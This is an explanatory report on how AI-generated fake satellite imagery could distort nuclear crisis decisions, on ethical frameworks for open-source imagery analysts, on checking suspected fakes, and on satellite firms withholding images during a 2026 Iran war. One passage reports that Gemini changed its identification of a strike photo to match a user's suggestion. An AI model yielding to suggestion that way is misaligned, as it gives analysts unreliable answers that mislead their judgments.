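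A backlog of unchecked reports can affect a leader's briefing even if nobody believes a fake. If a report hasn't been checked by the time the briefing is due, an official has to leave it out or include it with a warning. He will probably include it, because leaving out a true report of an attack could be disastrous. If he includes ten doubtful reports, the briefing may make the other side look far more active than it is.

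### Lin's argument and the case against it

In *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), an excerpt from his Bulletin article published by the Genetic Literacy Project, Lin argues that fabricated material floods analysts with plausible false leads that they have to treat as potentially meaningful. People who are short of time then think less carefully, which makes them easier to deceive. He concludes that a false report of something very unlikely could therefore lead to a decision with enormous consequences.

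He illustrates this with three hypothetical scenarios, which in Drollette's outline show AI shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and disrupting the signals nuclear states use to show each other their intentions. The danger to signals is perhaps the least obvious. A government that wants to calm a crisis might bring its bombers home and let the other side's satellites see them land. If a convincing fake video of bombers taking off appears an hour later, the other side may not know which to believe, and the first government may not realise that its signal has failed.

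Lin's account of how errors could build up is convincing, but the cases from 2026 do not support his stronger claim that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. They show that fakes are common and sometimes reach newspapers, but not that they outweighed intelligence in anybody's briefing.

The Federation of American Scientists article is alarmed about Google, but its author doubts that false satellite images alone are likely to start wars or influence targeting, and worries more about panic, confusion and sudden changes in public opinion. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further in playing down the danger from AI itself. It responds to fears about AI in nuclear decision-making, which have been raised at the United Nations and at summits between the United States and China. It is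 a reasonable answer to people who expect a machine to order a launch, but it does little to answer Hanham, because people make the fatal decision in both of the accidents she described.

Experience so far favours the sceptics. The Iran war produced many fakes, and none is known to have led to a nuclear move. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war was a poor test of how fakes would affect a crisis between two nuclear powers. A conflict between India and Pakistan would be a better test. The Irregular Warfare Center notes that they share a contested border and have been through at least three nuclear crises. There are reports of fabricated nuclear alerts during their fighting in May 2025, but the evidence is too thin to establish whether anyone in either government saw them or acted on them.

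AI may also affect a crisis before any false picture appears. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI's main effect will be on how people think about escalation. The Irregular Warfare Center describes one way this could go wrong. If a pre-emptive strike comes out as the best option in six out of ten AI wargame simulations, planners may remember that number when they assess a real threat, even though it reflects only the game's assumptions. An officer who has seen the result might need less evidence to believe that the other side is about to strike.

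The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* concedes that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before, but warns that several small failures could compound. Erin Dumbacher, in the article that Detector Media summarises, is similarly concerned about convincing fakes combined with automated early-warning systems. A fake video on social media could make a radar operator more willing to believe a faulty reading, even though it could not cause one.

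That would make the kind of accident Hanham described in 2018 more likely. For example, North Korean officers who expect an exercise to turn into an invasion might see a fake video of American bombers taking off from Guam, then receive a fuzzy picture from a mountain-top sensor a few minutes later. They might have doubted either one alone, but the video seems to explain the picture.

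## Checking evidence before publishing it

An analyst who finds something alarming in an image can rarely be certain about it, but she can decide how to handle her doubts before other people act on the finding. Hanham's 2022 workbook gives a procedure for this, which she adapted from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. She based the exercises on dilemmas from her interviews with analysts. The interviews are good evidence of what worries analysts, but they cannot show that the procedure improves decisions.

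### Five steps

The analyst begins by writing down the dilemma in her own words. Hanham wants her to check that it is an ethical question and not a legal or financial one. Analysts also tend to confuse ethics with accuracy. The Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2021) is based on interviews with 20 analysts and 8 journalists, some of whom answered questions about ethics by describing how carefully they checked their facts.

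One analyst interviewed had studied images of American bases in Iraq after Iran fired missiles at them in January 2020. Washington was playing down the attack, but the missiles seemed to have hit what Iran said they had hit. The analyst trusted the finding but hesitated to publish it, because a public argument about it might push the president to escalate, and further checking of the images would not have settled whether it would.

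The analyst next gathers the facts, including which tools she has and whom she can ask for help. She then weighs her options using six approaches to ethics, which focus on consequences, rights, fairness, the common good, her own character, and relationships between the people affected. These approaches can conflict. In the Sunan case, Hanham imagines Jungho arguing that publishing treats everyone equally, while Olivia argues that the risk of war outweighs the benefit of informing the public. "They are both right," Hanham writes. That is fair to both students but gives them no way to choose between the arguments. Olivia's probably deserves more weight if a mistake could contribute to a nuclear war.

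Hanham's most useful advice is that analysts have more choices than publishing or staying silent. They can wait, publish part of what they know, work with a journalist experienced in the subject, or inform a limited audience. Waiting may bring a better image, but it may come too late to matter. A partial account can leave out an uncertain label, though readers may supply one themselves. A good journalist can prevent a misleading headline but will also want a story. A limited audience can examine the finding without alarming the public, but this helps only if someone in that audience can act.

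Before acting, the analyst tests her decision on a colleague she trusts, or imagines announcing it on television. If she has decided to publish, she can read the draft aloud and check that it states the limits of the data. Hanham suggests practising the headline and first paragraph, since most people read no further and would miss an error margin in the ninth paragraph. The analyst then acts, records what happened and compares it with what she expected.

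### Four hours to decide about Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. Forty-eight hours later, an analyst, whom Open Nuclear Network does not name, obtained a satellite image of the reactors. She thought the damage and possible radiation exposure were far worse than implied by the government's evacuation zone, which the 2019 workshop summary gives as 25 kilometres. She believed she might be the only person with the image, and she had four hours to decide what to do.

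Workshop participants practised on this case with an earlier, ten-question version of the Markkula framework. Hanham's five steps also fit the case. The dilemma was that residents might be in danger without knowing it, but an alarming picture could add to the chaos and hinder rescuers.

The analyst could see wrecked buildings, but not how much radioactive material was escaping or where the wind would carry it. She would have needed to know both to advise people 30 kilometres away to leave. She also could not be sure what Japanese officials already knew. In four hours she might have reached a reactor engineer and someone who understood the weather, but probably not many more people.

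Waiting for another image could easily have used up the four hours the analyst had. If she had published the picture without estimating the radiation, frightened readers would have made their own estimates. A journalist could have asked the government for a response, which would have put an official answer on the record but taken some of that time. The analyst chose not to publish and instead sent the information to contacts in several governments and nongovernmental organisations.

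Both choices would be uncomfortable for the analyst under Hanham's television test, because she would have to tell viewers either that she had kept a warning from them or that her picture might have led people to crowd the roads ambulances needed. The private warning seems the best available choice, mainly because governments could combine her image with radiation measurements she did not have.

The warning also escaped public scrutiny. Residents could not question her reading of the image or, if officials ignored it, ask them why. The workshop's organisers say that analysts should be accountable to the public, which is difficult when the public does not know about a warning. They do not report whether anyone who received the warning acted on it. The analyst could have reduced the problem by asking for a reply within an hour or two, publishing a limited account if none came, and releasing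 the whole exchange after the emergency.

Analysts can consult officials without obeying them. One analyst told the Stanley Center about finding what looked like an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear activities. Official contacts wanted a delay, but the analyst published anyway, and inspectors later gained access to the site. Another analyst, who was tracking a terrorist group in Africa, came across an American and allied military operation and agreed to keep quiet about it. The Stanley Center partly fictionalised some of its stories to protect people's identities, so the details may not be exact. In a nuclear crisis, the official an analyst consults may work for one of the governments in the dispute and have reasons to want an image published or hidden.

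### The warhead measurements Hanham withheld

According to Hanham and Shin, the purported warhead that Hanham had measured was a round, silver object in photographs North Korea released in 2017. Hanham wanted to know whether it was small and light enough for several of the country's missiles. She estimated its size using a missile in the background, Kim Jong Un's height and pictures of the building's interior from several angles. She also studied the wires and the pattern of hexagons and pentagons on its surface. She held back both the measurements and a comparison of the object with other warheads.

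While the analyst at Sunan had to worry about being wrong, Hanham worried that publishing accurate details might help somebody design a weapon. Her attention could also lend credibility to a propaganda campaign. But she wanted the public to understand the threat, and in 2020 she and Shin still found the dilemma difficult.

Hanham's silence could only have kept information from other would-be bomb makers, since North Korea's engineers had the object in front of them. It is hard to say how much those others would have learned from measurements of the outside, and the weapons designers best able to judge usually cannot discuss it. Her later advice suggests that she could have compromised by saying whether the object looked small enough for a missile without giving its dimensions. That would have answered the public's main question, although a "yes" would still have helped the propaganda.

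### Codes, reviewers and an ombudsman

Most of the analysts interviewed for the Stanley Center used no ethical framework, and several of their stories are about people deciding alone. In 2020, Hanham and Shin wrote that Open Nuclear Network had a code of ethics for its staff and was beginning to organise internal peer review and red teaming, with trusted outsiders consulted before publication. It was also preparing ways to handle disagreements within the team and to correct errors quickly and publicly.

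Participants in the July 2019 workshop suggested a network whose members would review one another's work and decide whether to support it. They also proposed an ombudsman, a neutral person who would investigate complaints of bad practice and settle disputes. In her workbook, Hanham advises organisations writing a code to consult analysts as well as leaders, and to state whether the code is compulsory and what happens to people who break it.

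The workshop's organisers admit there is "little evidence" that codes improve ethical practice. Open Nuclear Network said it would make compliance a condition of employment, which would let it enforce its code, but only on its own staff. Hanham and Shin also warn analysts against using a code as a checklist instead of thinking about each case.

Peer review looks like the stronger proposal, because a second reader can find a mistake the author missed. But reviewers mostly look for factual and legal problems and, as Hanham notes, rarely consider ethics. The Stanley Center's interviews support her. In a crisis, it would be worth asking every reviewer what a frightened official might do after reading the draft.

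Workshop participants saw the time that reviews take as a serious difficulty. One analyst told the Stanley Center that people once had days, weeks or months to study an image, whereas reporters may now want a comment within minutes. An analyst who has four hours, as at Fukushima, has time for a one-hour review. If there are only ten minutes, the analyst can still describe what is visible without interpreting it. A list of reviewers who have agreed in advance to answer the phone would reduce the delay.

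Analysts also fear that a rival, perhaps one with less expertise, will publish first. A review network could make this worse, because the field is so specialised that the people able to review a draft may be working on the same story, and one of them could use the draft. This may be partly why participants expected building trust to take effort. If rivals trusted each other, though, they could agree to hold a finding for a few hours so that none of them had to rush.

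None of these arrangements binds an anonymous account, because an ombudsman cannot discipline someone nobody can identify. Much of the open-source community ignores ethical questions, according to Scientific American's *Amid War in Ukraine, Open-Source Intelligence Investigators Need Better Ethics*. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes people who posed as open-source analysts during the Iran war and passed off AI-generated satellite images as intelligence.

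Workshop participants suggested creating teams to rebut false or shoddy analysis, and journalists can refuse to quote people who do not show how they reached their conclusions. Both measures may limit how far a bad claim spreads, but they cannot stop anyone from posting it. A stricter rule, such as quoting only accredited analysts, would also shut out capable amateurs. Some Stanley Center interviewees were already worried about that kind of gatekeeping.

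### Checking a suspected synthetic image

None of the workbook's case studies is about a fake image, so applying its steps to one goes beyond Hanham's own advice. Most of the extra work is in gathering the facts. Suppose that during a nuclear crisis an anonymous account posts a satellite picture of six missile launchers outside their garages. The label gives a company's name and that morning's date.

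The analyst would first look for the earliest copy of the picture and ask whoever posted it for the original file. She would also compare the picture with older images of the base. If every parked car and shadow matches an older image, somebody has probably added the launchers. The Decoder reports that the false picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar was an altered Google Earth image.

Matching the buildings in a video to a real place is no longer enough to show that the video is genuine. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by three staff members of the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a video from June 2025 that seemed to show an Israeli strike in Iran. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened. Fact-checkers identified the location and called the video genuine, but specialists using AI-detection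 tools found blurring and odd movements that suggested manipulation, and the disagreement remained unresolved.

A fake picture can therefore show a real event. Proving that the picture of the six launchers is fake would not prove that the launchers are still in their garages.

Shadows offer a partial check on the date and time a picture was taken. The length of a shadow on level ground is the height of the object divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A building 10 metres high casts a shadow of 17.3 metres when the sun is at 30 degrees, and 8.4 metres when it is at 50 degrees. With 70-centimetre pixels, those shadows are about 25 and 12 pixels long, so they might reveal that a picture is from the wrong season. But a forger who starts with a genuine picture from the same season and hour would already have the right shadows.

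The analyst would then ask the company whether its satellite took the picture and whether it will release the original. If the original shows no launchers, that settles the question. If the company says it has no such image, the label is false, though the picture might still have come from another satellite.

She would also look for an independent image, taken by a different satellite. The Washington Post did this in 2026 after Iranian media published satellite images of damage to American bases. According to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), the newspaper worked out the locations of 128 images and checked 109 of them against pictures from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite programme.

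*Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) adds that the reporters laid the Iranian images over the latest sharp pictures they could get from Planet. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were genuine, even though they came from one side in the war. In older Planet images, the reporters found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran had not shown. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 sites.

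This method suits ruined buildings but would work less well for the launchers, which could drive away between two satellite passes. Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 metres across at best, too coarse to show the launchers clearly. The analyst would need a sharp image taken at nearly the same time, which usually only a government or a commercial company could supply.

Software cannot replace these checks. WITNESS staff found that Google's Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, but identified it as a fire in Los Angeles when the user suggested that. The tests for which they give a date are from October 2025, and newer models may do better. An answer that changes with the wording of the question is still poor evidence, because another analyst cannot reliably reproduce it.

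Programs that detect fakes raise false alarms, just as software watching missile garages would. If 10 of 100 suspicious images were fake, a detector that caught 90 percent of the fakes but flagged 10 percent of the genuine images would flag nine of each, so half its flags would be wrong. A flag should therefore lead to more checking, not a public accusation.

If doubts remain, the analyst should say exactly what they are. She might write: "This image appears to show six vehicles at the base. The company named on it has not confirmed it, and we have found no second image from today." She should also say whether the shapes could be something other than launchers, since a genuine picture can still have a wrong caption. The WITNESS staff recommend documenting every step so that others can repeat it. The analyst could also take one of Hanham's other options and send the picture to the company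 and a few specialists without posting it, because even a post that calls it doubtful would help it spread.

### When companies hold back their images

These checks depend on companies that may be unwilling to help. On 6 March 2026, a week into the Iran war, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf region by four days. CJR reports that on 11 March Planet extended the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to include all of Iran. On 4 April the company made the hold indefinite and backdated it to 9 March. Shakil (2026) reports for Reuters that the American government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same.

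Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack American and allied forces. That is a serious reason for a delay, although CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. Sam Lair, a researcher at CNS, where Hanham used to work, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem, but he was not sure an indefinite delay would.

Even the four-day hold was too long for analysts. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. Just before the hold, news organisations had used commercial satellite images to show that American forces had probably hit an elementary school, killing 175 people. The Pentagon had initially disputed this. If the strike had come a week later, reporters would have had no new images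 from Planet during those first days.

The hold also weakened one of the simplest tests for a fake, which is to check whether the company's catalogue contains an image from the date on the label. A missing image is normally a good reason to doubt the label, but it meant very little during the hold. A forger could put Planet's name on a picture knowing that most customers could not look up the original.

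CJR reports that analysts found substitutes: some bought single images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars, and Bellingcat used European radar data to map damage. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) cites Kevin O'Connell, a former American space official, as saying that Chinese companies also offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped showing. If he is right, the restrictions may have hurt journalists more than the armed forces they were meant to hinder.

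Eli Kener (2026) reported in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that in early July, Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. Analysts could then correct mistakes from the spring, but too late to help anyone who had to make a decision in April. Militarnyi reports that by November, Planet had restored only part of its Middle East coverage.

A company that withholds its pictures could still tell analysts whether an image with its name on it is genuine. It would not have to release anything new, and an analyst could have an answer within hours. But if the company confirmed a picture of an American base, Iran would also learn that the picture was real.
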